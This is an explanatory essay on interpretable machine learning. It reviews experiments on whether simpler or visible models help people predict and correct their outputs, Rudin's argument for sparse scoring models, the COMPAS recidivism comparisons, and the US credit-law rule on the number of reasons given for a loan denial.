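$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

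For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the shorter model gives $350,000 + $925,000 − $260,000, or $1,015,000. The longer model kept these numbers and added weights for six more variables, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway.

Some participants could see the model's weights, while others saw only its answer. The researchers chose apartments that both models priced the same to the nearest $100,000, and everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The groups therefore differed only in how many variables their model used and whether they could see its weights.

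In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten apartments along with the model's prices and the real ones. Then, for each of 12 new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the sale price themselves. A fifth group had no model. The averages below, from the 2021 version of the paper, cover the first ten new apartments, which had ordinary layouts.

| What people saw | Error in predicting the model | Gap between their estimate and the model's | Error in estimating the sale price |
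|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight variables, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two variables, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight variables, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The apartments sold for about $1.2 million on average. People who could see the weights predicted the model's output much better than people who couldn't when it had two variables, but seeing the weights didn't help when it had eight. With eight variables, the average error was slightly larger for people who saw the weights than for those who didn't.

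Anyone who calculated the price exactly would have been off by at most $50,000, because the display rounded the model's prices. Many participants must therefore have been estimating, even with only two variables. They had little reason to work through the formula, since they earned a flat $2.50 however accurate they were. The longer formula gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, to correct for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and a reader could easily take this for a mistake. Some of the difficulty may have come from that weight rather than from the number of variables.

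The researchers also expected people to follow the short, visible model more closely than the long, hidden one. They found no significant difference. People's estimates differed from the model's by an average of $155,000 with the short, visible model and $151,000 with the long, hidden one. Going by the prices in the paper's appendix, the model's average error on these ten apartments was only about $170,000, so people would have been more accurate if they had followed it instead of adjusting its answers.

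A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave almost the same pattern. When the weights were visible, participants' errors in predicting the model's output were $12,000 with two variables and $26,000 with eight, compared with $20,000 and $22,000 when the weights were hidden.

### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The last two apartments in each of these experiments had layouts that the model handled badly. One was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-variable model priced it at $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models priced it at about $1.5 million.

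The formula goes wrong because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. A third bathroom is worth much less in a one-bedroom apartment than in a large one, so the true price depends on an interaction between bedrooms and bathrooms that the additive model leaves out.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected people who could see the weights to be better at catching this, but they stayed closer to the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who couldn't. Their estimates of the real apartment's sale price were also less accurate, and people with no model were the most accurate. Both results also appeared in the experiment with lower prices.

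In the first experiment, the three-bathroom estimates did not differ significantly between the two-variable and eight-variable models. Even a formula with two weights caused the harm, so a limit on working memory is a poor explanation for it. The researchers suggest instead that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself. In the 2021 version, they specify that they mean visual overload, which affects what people notice on a display, not overload of working memory.

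Anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen, may also have played a part. People who could see the short formula were good at predicting the excessive price it would give, and their prediction was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People who couldn't see the weights wrongly assumed that the model would account for the strange layout, so they predicted a lower price and had that lower number in front of them.

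### Estimating first and pointing out the oddity

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all 12 apartments before they heard about any model. They then saw the model's price for each apartment and could revise their estimate. This let the researchers measure how much people moved towards the model:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's price} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

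Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a model price of $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved halfway, so the weight given to the model's price is 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between the model with few variables and visible weights and the one with more variables and hidden weights. People who could see the model's weights were also no longer worse at correcting its large mistakes. They may have already noticed the strange layouts while making their first estimates. The screen also now showed them their own first estimate instead of their prediction of the model's price.

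In a small trial run for this experiment, seeing a short formula also moved people's first estimates for new apartments closer to the model's price, before they saw that price. They had apparently learned roughly how much the model added for each bathroom and square foot. Designers of simple models would hope for this, but people who learn a model's weights may also learn its mistakes.

The fourth experiment tested whether people were overlooking the layouts. It used only the two-variable model, with 800 new participants, and removed the step in which people predicted the model's price. Half the participants saw a red warning on the unusual apartments that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was odd and that they should take it into account.

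Without the message, people who could see the weights again accepted more of the model's excessive prices. With the message, participants made larger corrections on average, and the difference between those who could see the weights and those who couldn't disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the remaining difference was not significant, but the message may not have removed it entirely.

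The message worked under favorable conditions, since it identified the two facts that didn't fit together. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a second model could learn to flag unusual cases automatically. A lender could use one to flag applicants with a high income and a very short credit history, for example. But a lending model can also be wrong about common kinds of applicant. If it undervalued everyone who was self-employed, a detector of unusual cases wouldn't flag them for that, because self-employment is common.

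Belton and colleagues' 2025 lending experiment had a similar result: the people who saw the exact rule were the least likely to challenge the wrongful refusal. They earned more for correct judgements, so a lack of incentive probably doesn't fully explain why showing people a formula fails to help.

The visible formula clearly helped the researchers in the apartment study. They read the weights, noticed the $350,000 per bathroom, and designed the three-bathroom apartment to make that figure absurd. They point out that this would have been harder with a hidden model. The participants only judged apartments one at a time, as they appeared. A visible formula may therefore distract someone checking individual decisions but help someone working out where the model will fail.

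### What longer rules cost

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) measured how many more seconds people took when explanations were more complex. It reported six experiments about fictional aliens, three on recipes and three on medicines. Participants used a set of if–then lines, such as one recommending dairy or vegetables if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy. The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed the results of only 367, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions.

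| Change to the rule set | Added time, recipes | Added time, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each line's output | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 seconds (not significant) | 1.9 seconds (not significant) |

These figures count only correct answers. Going from two lines to ten added about 9 seconds, while going from one intermediate concept to five added about 24 seconds.

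According to the paper's text, extra lines and output terms had a significant effect only in the recipe experiments, but its table shows significant effects only in the medicine experiments. The researchers ran 66 tests, so they required a p-value below about 0.0008 (0.05 divided by 66) to guard against chance findings. The medicine results meet that threshold, at 0.00001 for lines and 0.00007 for output terms, while the recipe results, at 0.003 and 0.04, do not. The text seems to have swapped the two sets of experiments, although the estimates are similar enough that the error would matter little.

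An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that a rule set can use more than once. A lender's rule set might have one line, "If a payment is late, card use is above 90%, and the loan is large, refuse." Or it could first define "overstretched" as a late payment with card use above 90%, then use a shorter line, "If the applicant is overstretched and the loan is large, refuse."

People took about eight seconds longer with named concepts in the recipe experiments and 13 seconds longer in the medicine experiments. The researchers had expected them to be faster, because the lines that used the names were shorter. Each name needed a line for its definition, which added three lines on average. At about a second a line, this explains only about three seconds of the delay. The researchers suggest that people had to go back and forth between two lines when concepts were named, but could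 work out the answer within one long line when they weren't.

This is consistent with the evidence that chunks help people remember more, because a name becomes a chunk only after someone has learned it. Every question had a new alien with new rules, so each name was one more thing for participants to look up. A loan officer who has used the word "overstretched" for years might well be faster with the named version. The paper cites a 2016 study by Ute Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes sped up simulation.

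None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed and kept only those who had already shown they could do the task. When the researchers tried time limits in early trials, people made many more mistakes. A clerk with a hundred files to check by five o'clock might make more errors with a longer rule instead of taking more time.

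Accuracy did fall in another 2019 study, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, by Dylan Slack and colleagues. They gave 1,000 people decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks, and counted the operations each one required. The more operations a model required, the less accurate people were at simulating it and at answering "what if" questions. The eight-variable apartment formula takes eight multiplications and eight additions or subtractions, compared with two of each for the short one.

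### When more information helps

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* cites 2011 research by Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable than smaller ones. It also cites a 2013 study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, who varied how sound (free of false statements) and how complete the explanations of a recommendation system were. People needed complete explanations to form an accurate picture of the system.

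A model with very few variables can also look wrong. Participants in the apartment experiments saw eight facts about each apartment, and those with the two-variable model knew it ignored six of them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have thought it too simple to trust, because nobody told them that the other six variables added almost nothing to the model's accuracy.

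A short explanation of a complex model usually has to leave something out or get something slightly wrong. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in a study of 200 people. Participants saw graphs of a quantity over time and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each one in class A or class B. A highlighted stretch of the graph was supposed to show which part had determined the AI's answer. This imitates a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

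The researchers had built the classifier, so they knew which part of the graph really mattered. The highlighting overlapped with that part completely for one group, and by 85%, 70% or 55% for the others. Everyone had 20 practice graphs with feedback, then 20 without.

People predicted the AI less accurately with 70% overlap than with 100%, but reducing the overlap further to 55% made no difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so it doesn't show that an explanation can be 15% wrong without doing harm. The decline came mainly from fewer people working out the AI's rule, rather than from everyone doing slightly worse.

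Even with perfectly correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than guessing. A few predicted the AI well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used, as did some of Popowski and colleagues' participants. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the highlighting was completely correct. People who use real feature attributions seldom know how correct the attributions are, so they seldom know whether to trust their own sense of having understood.

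Baer and colleagues chose meaningless graphs so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. That allows a clean test of the explanations, but an auditor reviewing a loan decision knows what income is and roughly why it matters. She might notice a misleading explanation that no participant in this study could have recognised.

### A threshold or a gradual decline?

If people could handle at most seven variables, their performance should stay level up to seven and then drop sharply. None of these experiments could have shown such a drop, because none gave people the same task with two variables, three, four and so on up to about ten.

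The apartment study compared models with two and eight variables, so its results would look the same whether people had a limit at four, a limit at seven or no particular limit. The rule sets had two, five or ten lines, and people were about as accurate with ten as with fewer. But the lines stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them. Every question also depended on exactly three observations, so a longer rule set gave people more text to search but not more facts about the alien to combine. The researchers estimated the extra time per line by fitting a linear trend to the response times, which would hide a sudden jump.

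Performance can get much worse without any threshold. Suppose someone gets each arithmetic operation right 98% of the time, no matter how many she has to do. She would get a calculation with four operations right about 92% of the time, and one with 16 operations about 72% of the time. Slack and colleagues' results look like this gradual decline. The apartment results might too, although many of those participants were probably estimating instead of calculating.

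The best evidence for a steep drop is still Halford and colleagues' 2005 experiment, which tested interactions between variables. The apartment models had no interactions, and for additive models a gradual decline is more plausible. None of these experiments supports the popular figure of seven to nine.

### Are these participants anything like auditors?

Most of the participants were members of the public doing a short online task for a small payment. An auditor may have weeks, a calculator and access to the model, and she can choose which cases to examine. She would calculate the model's output or have a computer do it, so the participants' errors of $132,000 and $261,000 in predicting the apartment models' outputs are little guide to how she would perform.

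The failure to notice large mistakes is more likely to carry over to professionals, because it doesn't seem to come from bad arithmetic. The 2021 version of the apartment paper cites a study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists over-trusted and misused two tools for explaining models, one of which displays additive models as graphs. But Baer and colleagues cite a study of people identifying birds with help from an AI, in which incorrect explanations harmed non-experts more than experts. Knowing the subject may protect people more than knowing machine learning does.

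Real audits are harder than these experiments in at least one respect. Two of the 12 apartments had bizarre layouts (two of eight in the fourth experiment), whereas an auditor might read hundreds of sensible decisions before she reaches a bad one, and by then she may have stopped looking closely.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own prediction before they see the model's, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. They didn't test either idea directly, though their experiments give some support to the first. An auditor could read the surgeon's application and write down "approve" before looking at the lender's score. She might then notice that the refusal is strange. Predicting first will help less with ordinary borderline applicants, whom she may judge less accurately than the model does.

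## Can a model be made small enough to follow without losing accuracy?

The researchers in the apartment study found the two-variable model's worst mistake by reading its weights. Auditors could check the models used by lenders, courts and hospitals in the same way if models with so few variables predicted as well as larger ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that they often do, at least for structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or income).

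Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, recommends using a sparse model from the start, meaning one with few variables or few rules. She objects to the common practice of keeping a model that nobody can follow and adding a second, simpler model to explain it. If the second model matched the first perfectly, it could replace the first. If it agrees with the first in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which those are. Two models with the same outputs may also work differently. In the US criminal records that Rudin has studied, age and past offences are correlated with race, so an explanation based on race could match the outputs of a model that never uses race.

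One reason she gives is that people can handle "at most 7 ± 2 cognitive entities at once", citing Miller's 1956 paper and Cowan's 2010 paper. But Cowan's paper puts the limit at three to five, and neither paper measured how well people understand a formula.

The error only slightly weakens her argument, because she doesn't use the number to decide how big a model should be. Her methods balance size against accuracy, and one of her earlier papers gives ten variables as an example of a limit, which is above Miller's range. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* also cites Miller, but says that only experiments can show how sparse an explanation needs to be.

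### Finding a short score

Doctors have developed hundreds of short scores. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, give its five lines:

| Patient has | Points |
|---|---|
| Recent heart failure | 1 |
| High blood pressure | 1 |
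| Age of 75 or over | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| A previous stroke or mini-stroke | 2 |

A 78-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a previous stroke, but no diabetes or heart failure, scores 1 point for her age, 1 for her blood pressure and 2 for the stroke, a total of 4 out of 6. Her doctor can add this up without a computer and see that the stroke accounts for half of it.

A panel of experts agreed on those points without fitting them to data. Ustun and Rudin's method, SLIM, searches past cases for a score that is equally short but as accurate as possible. It looks for the points b that minimise

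$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[y_i\big(b_0+\textstyle\sum_j b_j x_{ij}\big)\le 0\Big]\;+\;C\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}[b_j\neq 0]$$

There are N past cases, and x_ij is the value of variable j in case i. The outcome y_i is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The symbol **1** equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The first part is the share of cases the score gets wrong, and the second part is a penalty of C for each variable it uses. A third, tiny term makes SLIM choose points of 1 and 1 over 2 and 2 when both give the same decisions.

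If C is 0.01, a variable has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Suppose the best score with five variables misclassifies 200 of 1,000 past loans, and the best score with six misclassifies 195. The totals are 0.200 + 0.05 = 0.250 and 0.195 + 0.06 = 0.255, so SLIM chooses the shorter score. A user can also set a firm limit on the number of variables or on the rate of false alarms.

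The points are usually whole numbers from −10 to 10, which makes a score easy to add up but makes accurate points hard to find. With ten variables there are 21^10 (about 17 trillion) ways to assign the points, so the algorithm has to rule out large groups of them without trying each one. Fitting an ordinary regression and rounding the weights is quicker but can make the score less accurate. Ustun and Rudin report that SLIM finds accurate scores within minutes.

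A later algorithm, RiskSLIM, assigns a probability to each total. Rudin shows a five-line score that RiskSLIM produced to predict whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. Each line adds or subtracts one point, based on previous arrests or age. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50.0% and 2 means 73.1%, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

People aged 18 to 24 get one of those points. A man with no other points has a predicted risk of 50% if he leaves the day before his 25th birthday and 27% if he leaves the day after. A reader can spot this implausible jump quickly because the score is so short. But the shortness also causes the jump, because a longer model could lower the risk gradually with age.

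### A curve for each variable

An additive model can avoid such jumps by using a curve for each variable instead of a few points. For card use, the horizontal axis would run from 0% to 100% of the limit, and the height of the curve would show how much each level adds to or subtracts from the score. An auditor can check whether the curve goes in a sensible direction and has any strange bumps.

Suppose one curve shows that bankruptcy raises an applicant's score. The lender may have lent to people with a past bankruptcy only when a relative guaranteed the loan, so nearly all of those loans were repaid, and the model wrongly learned that bankruptcy is a good sign. An auditor who knows about lending could catch this without looking at any other curve.

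Some additive models also include a few pairwise terms, each of which the modeller can plot as a coloured grid with one variable along each side. In the lender's two-way interaction, the curve for card use could show the 20 points that everyone gains by cutting heavy use. The grid for card use and credit history would then show the extra 20 points for people with short histories. To see how card use affects a particular applicant, a reader has to check the card-use curve and every grid that includes card use.

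An auditor who spent a minute on each curve could look at 200 curves in three hours and 20 minutes. But 200 variables form 19,900 pairs, and looking at a grid for each pair at the same pace would take about 41 eight-hour days. A model meant for people to read can therefore include only a small fraction of the possible pairs.

An auditor who has checked every curve may still not know how the whole model behaves. Suppose 40 of the 200 variables are connected with renting a home, such as years at the current address, and each lowers a typical renter's score by one point. Each curve looks harmless, but together they lower that score by 40 points. To find this effect, the auditor has to think of comparing renters with homeowners and have a computer add up the differences. Variables that overlap can also have misleading curves, just as the longer apartment formula gave the total number of rooms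 a negative weight.

Additive models can be accurate enough for lending. In 2018, FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a black-box model to predict credit default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models predicted default as well as the black boxes did, though as a prize-winner she is not a neutral judge.

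### Age and previous convictions

The best-known test of a very small model comes from criminal justice. COMPAS is commercial software that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, used records from Broward County, Florida, to compare it with untrained people and with simple formulas.

The researchers recruited 400 people online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 real defendants. The descriptions gave seven features: age, sex, the current charge, how serious it was, and the numbers of earlier adult crimes, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right. Twenty people judged each of the 1,000 defendants, so they could also take a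 majority vote.

| Method | Features | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 137 or 6 (disputed) | 65% |
| One participant, on average | 7 | 62% |
| Majority vote of 20 participants | 7 | 67% |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 67% |
| Simple classifier using age and number of previous convictions | 2 | 67% |

Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) gives the figure for the two-feature classifier, and Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* gives the one for the regression. About 48% of the defendants were arrested again, so predicting no rearrests at all would have been right 52% of the time. All of these methods beat that by 10 to 15 percentage points.

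Rudin describes a rule list for the same county that performs about as well as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for

1. men aged 18 to 20,
2. people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and
3. anyone with more than three previous offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. Anyone who reads it can see, without an expert's help, that it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no previous offences but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. A court may find that unacceptable however accurate the list is.

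### Was the comparison fair?

Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 features are used to assess defendants' needs, and only six affect the risk score. The researchers replied, in an email quoted by the AI Incident Database, that two features did as well as COMPAS, however many it used. That is a fair defence of the two-feature classifier. But if equivant is right, the study compared two small models, so it provides little evidence about whether a small model can match one with 137 variables.

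The dispute also affects one of Rudin's arguments for small models. She points out that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms with over 130 entries will contain a mistake (about 73% for 130 entries). But if only six entries affect the risk score, typing errors would affect about 6% of scores.

equivant also suspected that the researchers had tested the two-feature classifier on the same cases they used to build it, which would make it look too accurate. This is unlikely to matter much, because a formula with two weights has little room to fit chance patterns in data on 7,214 defendants.

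Other critics thought the study had made the task too easy for people. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues pointed out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that participants saw almost only facts that help predict reoffending, whereas a judge has to pick those facts out of a thick file. Feedback after each answer also trained the participants, while judges rarely find out what happened to the people they released. COMPAS was also significantly more accurate than the average individual participant.

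Lin, Jung and colleagues tested these objections with 645 new participants in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). Under conditions like the original ones, they got nearly the same result, with people right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65% and a regression 68%. But people did worse than the algorithms on three other sets of cases. In one set, only 11% of defendants were arrested again for a violent crime. COMPAS and the regression were both right 89% of the time on that set, about the same as predicting that nobody would be arrested. People were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it.

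In two of the sets, some participants saw ten extra facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. They ranked offenders by risk little or no better than participants who didn't see those facts, much like the horse-racing handicappers with their 40 variables. A regression ranked offenders better with the extra facts. In one set, where 9% of offenders went back to prison, the half that the regression rated riskiest included 80% of those who returned, compared with 58% for the half that people rated riskiest. This is evidence against relying on a handful of variables, because a longer formula used information that a shorter one would have missed.

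Counting correct answers can hide differences between formulas. When very few people have a risk above 50%, the best yes-or-no prediction is "no" for almost everyone, however many variables a formula uses. Bansak (2019), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, raised a related problem using Dressel and Farid's data. He treated the share of the 20 participants who predicted that a defendant would reoffend as a probability, and checked whether these probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of defendants given a 70% risk should reoffend. The crowd was overconfident. Logistic regression was much better calibrated, and a more complex model did slightly better still.

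Most of these objections apply more to the untrained participants than to the simple formulas. A 2022 review, *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, also found that logistic regression predicts reoffending about as well as more complex methods such as random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees.

### Why so many models tie

Rudin explains these ties using the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is close to the best, for example within one percentage point. She argues that if the data allow a large and varied set of good models, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read.

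The Rashomon set tends to be large when outcomes are hard to predict. Someone may fail to repay a loan because of an illness or a divorce that nothing in the application could have revealed. No model can predict those defaults reliably, so the detailed patterns that distinguish one complex model from another may be mostly chance. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that noisier data also lead to a larger Rashomon ratio, the share of models under consideration that belong to the set. This happens because an analyst who sees complex models fail on new cases will usually restrict the search to simpler ones, and a larger share of those are about as good as the best.

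The argument gives a reason to look for a simple model but doesn't guarantee that one exists. The good models need to differ enough in their predictions that a simple one can come close to some of them, and the variables need to be meaningful. Finding a simple model can also be a hard computing problem. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests running several standard methods first. If they perform about equally well on new cases, the Rashomon set may be large, and it may be worth searching for a sparse model.

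Having many good models also creates a fairness problem. Two models that are each right 67% of the time could in theory disagree about 66% of applicants, if they never made the same mistake. Real models' mistakes overlap much more, but a lender that switches to an equally accurate simple model will still refuse some people whom the old one would have accepted. Rudin sees the choice of models as an advantage because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them, but a refused applicant may feel that the choice was arbitrary.

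### Where small models fall short

Sparse models don't work for photographs. A photograph may have millions of pixels, and a rule based on five of them would be useless because an object such as a bird can appear anywhere in the picture. Rudin accepts this, and agrees that the choice of algorithm matters much more for images and speech than for structured data. A model of language also needs to account for interactions among many variables, because the effect of a word depends on the words around it. "Not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a later sentence can reverse it again.

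Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never come across a high-stakes problem with structured data that required a black box. This is one researcher's experience, and it doesn't cover methods invented since. She also says that researchers exaggerate the advantage of complex models by tuning their own methods more carefully than the simpler ones they compare against. That is plausible, but supporters of simple models could favor their own methods in the same way.

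A small loss of accuracy can matter when there are many decisions. If a lender handles a million applications a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 10,000 more mistakes. But a model that people can read may help them improve the data. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by reading the models, finding errors in the records and correcting them.

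A lender could also use a large model that gives each person a short reason. Rudin's example is a list of conditions, such as a short credit history together with a previous bad debt, any one of which is enough for a refusal. A refused applicant needs to see only one condition that applies to her, but the list could have hundreds, and an auditor would still have to check them all.

### What a short rule can hide

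Suppose a lender's rule is "refuse anyone with a risk index above 50". The rule has one variable, but the index may combine thousands of facts about each applicant. Judged by its number of variables, the rule would look simpler than CHADS₂, a stroke-risk score with five. The length of a rule is therefore a poor guide to how easy it is to check, unless the reader also knows what goes into its variables.

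*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* allows for this by considering both what the units of an explanation are and how many it has. A unit could be a raw fact or a label like "neurological disorder", which stands for a collection of diseases. Like "creditworthiness", such a label is little help to an auditor who needs to know whether the hospital has classified the patients correctly.

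The same problem limits one attempt to make image models readable. Rudin describes a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might match the head, throat and feathers to those of a clay-coloured sparrow, then add up the similarities as a scorecard adds up points. Rudin says that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they came from. But another part of the network, with far too many weights to read, calculates how similar two heads are. If that part treats a shadow as a marking, the reader will see a high similarity score without knowing the reason for it.

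Even a simple input like "number of previous arrests" can be unfair. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, two people who have done the same things can have different arrest counts. An auditor can read every line of a rule that uses those counts and still miss the unfairness, because it is in the arrest records.

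## How many reasons does the law ask for?

Most rejected loan applicants get a letter with a few reasons and never see the lender's rule, however short it is. American law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s, but according to official guidance, more than four are unlikely to help.

### Four reasons in American credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. Under the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, as it stood in July 2026, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons and indicate the principal ones. It can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. A lender that refuses everyone with a risk index above 50 must therefore tell a refused applicant what raised her index. The lender can leave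 the reasons out of its first letter, but must then tell her that she has a right to ask for them.

The Board's version now applies mainly to certain car dealers. Most other lenders follow a similar version from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending. According to the official interpretations in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the rules apply whether a loan officer or a scoring system evaluates the applicant.

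The number four comes from the official commentary on section 1002.9(b)(2) of the CFPB's version. The commentary doesn't require any particular number of reasons, but it describes more than four as "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". A contributor to BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, quotes the comment in full and complains that colleagues misread it as a ban on giving five.

Under the commentary, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a variable counted against an applicant, so listing "length of residence" is enough. The applicant may therefore learn from the letter which variables mattered but not what would have changed the decision.

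A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, does set a maximum. When a lender refuses someone partly because of a credit score, it must disclose the score, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered it. The Federal Reserve Board (2011) explained that lenders must list up to four of these factors, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries. These factors explain the score, so they can differ from the lender's reasons for the refusal. An applicant's score may be low because of heavy card use, while the lender refuses her mainly because of her income.

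The CFPB applied these duties to complex algorithms in two circulars, which set out how it interprets the law. In 2022, it rejected the excuse that a lender can't know its reasons because its model is too complex. In 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest item on the government's sample form if it doesn't describe the real reason. A lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references", according to a passage reprinted by Compliance Alliance, which advises banks.

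The CFPB can withdraw a circular without changing the law. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and anyone relying on either circular should check whether it was among them. The regulation itself requires specific and principal reasons, so that duty doesn't depend on the circulars.

### Where the number came from

Congress wrote the duty to give reasons into the Act in 1976. That July, the Federal Reserve Board proposed rules to carry it out, and the New York Fed sent them to banks in its *Proposed Revision of Regulation B Implementing the 1976 Amendments* (1976). A lender that used the proposal's sample statement of reasons would comply with the law.

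Credit scoring made it harder to say which reasons were the principal ones. A loan officer can usually say why she turned down an application, even if she isn't entirely right. A scoring system may deduct a few points for every variable, so someone has to decide which deductions to mention. A 1979 paper by the Board's staff examined how the anti-discrimination rules should apply to scoring, and in August 1980 the Board asked for public comment on an interpretation about disclosing reasons. By the mid-1980s the official commentary included the sentence about four reasons.

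It is unclear how the Board arrived at four. The comment doesn't cite any research, and the match with Cowan's figure is probably a coincidence. Cowan didn't publish his case for a memory limit near four until 2001. In the early 1980s the famous number was still Miller's seven, although a few psychologists, such as Broadbent, already favoured a lower one. If the Board had taken its number from psychology, it would more likely have chosen seven.

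The memory limit would be a weak argument for listing four reasons anyway, because an applicant has the letter in front of her and can deal with each reason separately.

The Board was clearer about what the reasons are for. In *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1999), it wrote that the notice lets some people identify and fix credit problems, and may also help to detect unlawful discrimination. Whether four reasons are enough for either purpose depends on how much each variable contributes to a denial under the lender's rule.

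### An applicant who falls 72 points short

Suppose a lender's additive rule has 30 variables, and an applicant falls 72 points short of the cut-off. The table shows how many points she loses on each variable compared with the average person who only just passes. The figures are invented.

| Variable | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Share of card limit in use | 12 |
| Length of credit history | 9 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 7 |
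| Time since last missed payment | 5 |
| 26 other variables, at 1.5 points each | 39 |
| **Total** | **72** |

The lender sends her the first four reasons. They are true and specific, and each matters more than any variable left out. But together they account for only 33 of the 72 points, or 46%. If she raises all four to the level of someone who just passes, she will still be 39 points short, and the lender will refuse her again.

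Adding a few more reasons wouldn't help much. The lender would need to list six to cover half the shortfall and 21 to cover 80% of it. Four reasons would be much more informative if the lender relied on a handful of variables, as human judges usually do, but they become less informative as a model spreads its weight over more variables.

A lender could get around this by combining small reasons into a larger one. If all 26 minor variables reflect a thin credit record, the lender could write "limited credit experience", which would then be the biggest reason, at 39 points. But the applicant wouldn't know which of the 26 to work on, and the CFPB's example about bank references suggests that such a broad label might not be specific enough. A lender with many small reasons can therefore give a short, specific list only by leaving most of them out.

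The top four reasons also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. The official commentary accepts a comparison with applicants who scored at or slightly above the cut-off, as in the table, or with the average of all applicants. Suppose income is one of the 26 minor variables. The applicant loses 1.5 points on it compared with people who just passed, but if most of the lender's applicants are well off, she might lose 15 compared with the average. Income would then be the first reason on a letter that used the average but would be missing from one that used people who just passed, even though both letters would be accurate.

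Interactions cause a further problem, because the points lost on each variable are no longer well defined. Suppose another lender deducts 40 points from people who have both a short credit history and heavy card use, and nothing from people who have only one of the two. Many feature attribution methods would divide the 40 points using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages the loss each variable adds over every possible order of introducing the variables. Card use adds nothing if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is 20, and the same is true of credit history. But an applicant who cuts her card use gets back all 40 points, not 20. A fair division of the lost points can therefore be a poor guide to what she should do.

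### Saying what would have to change

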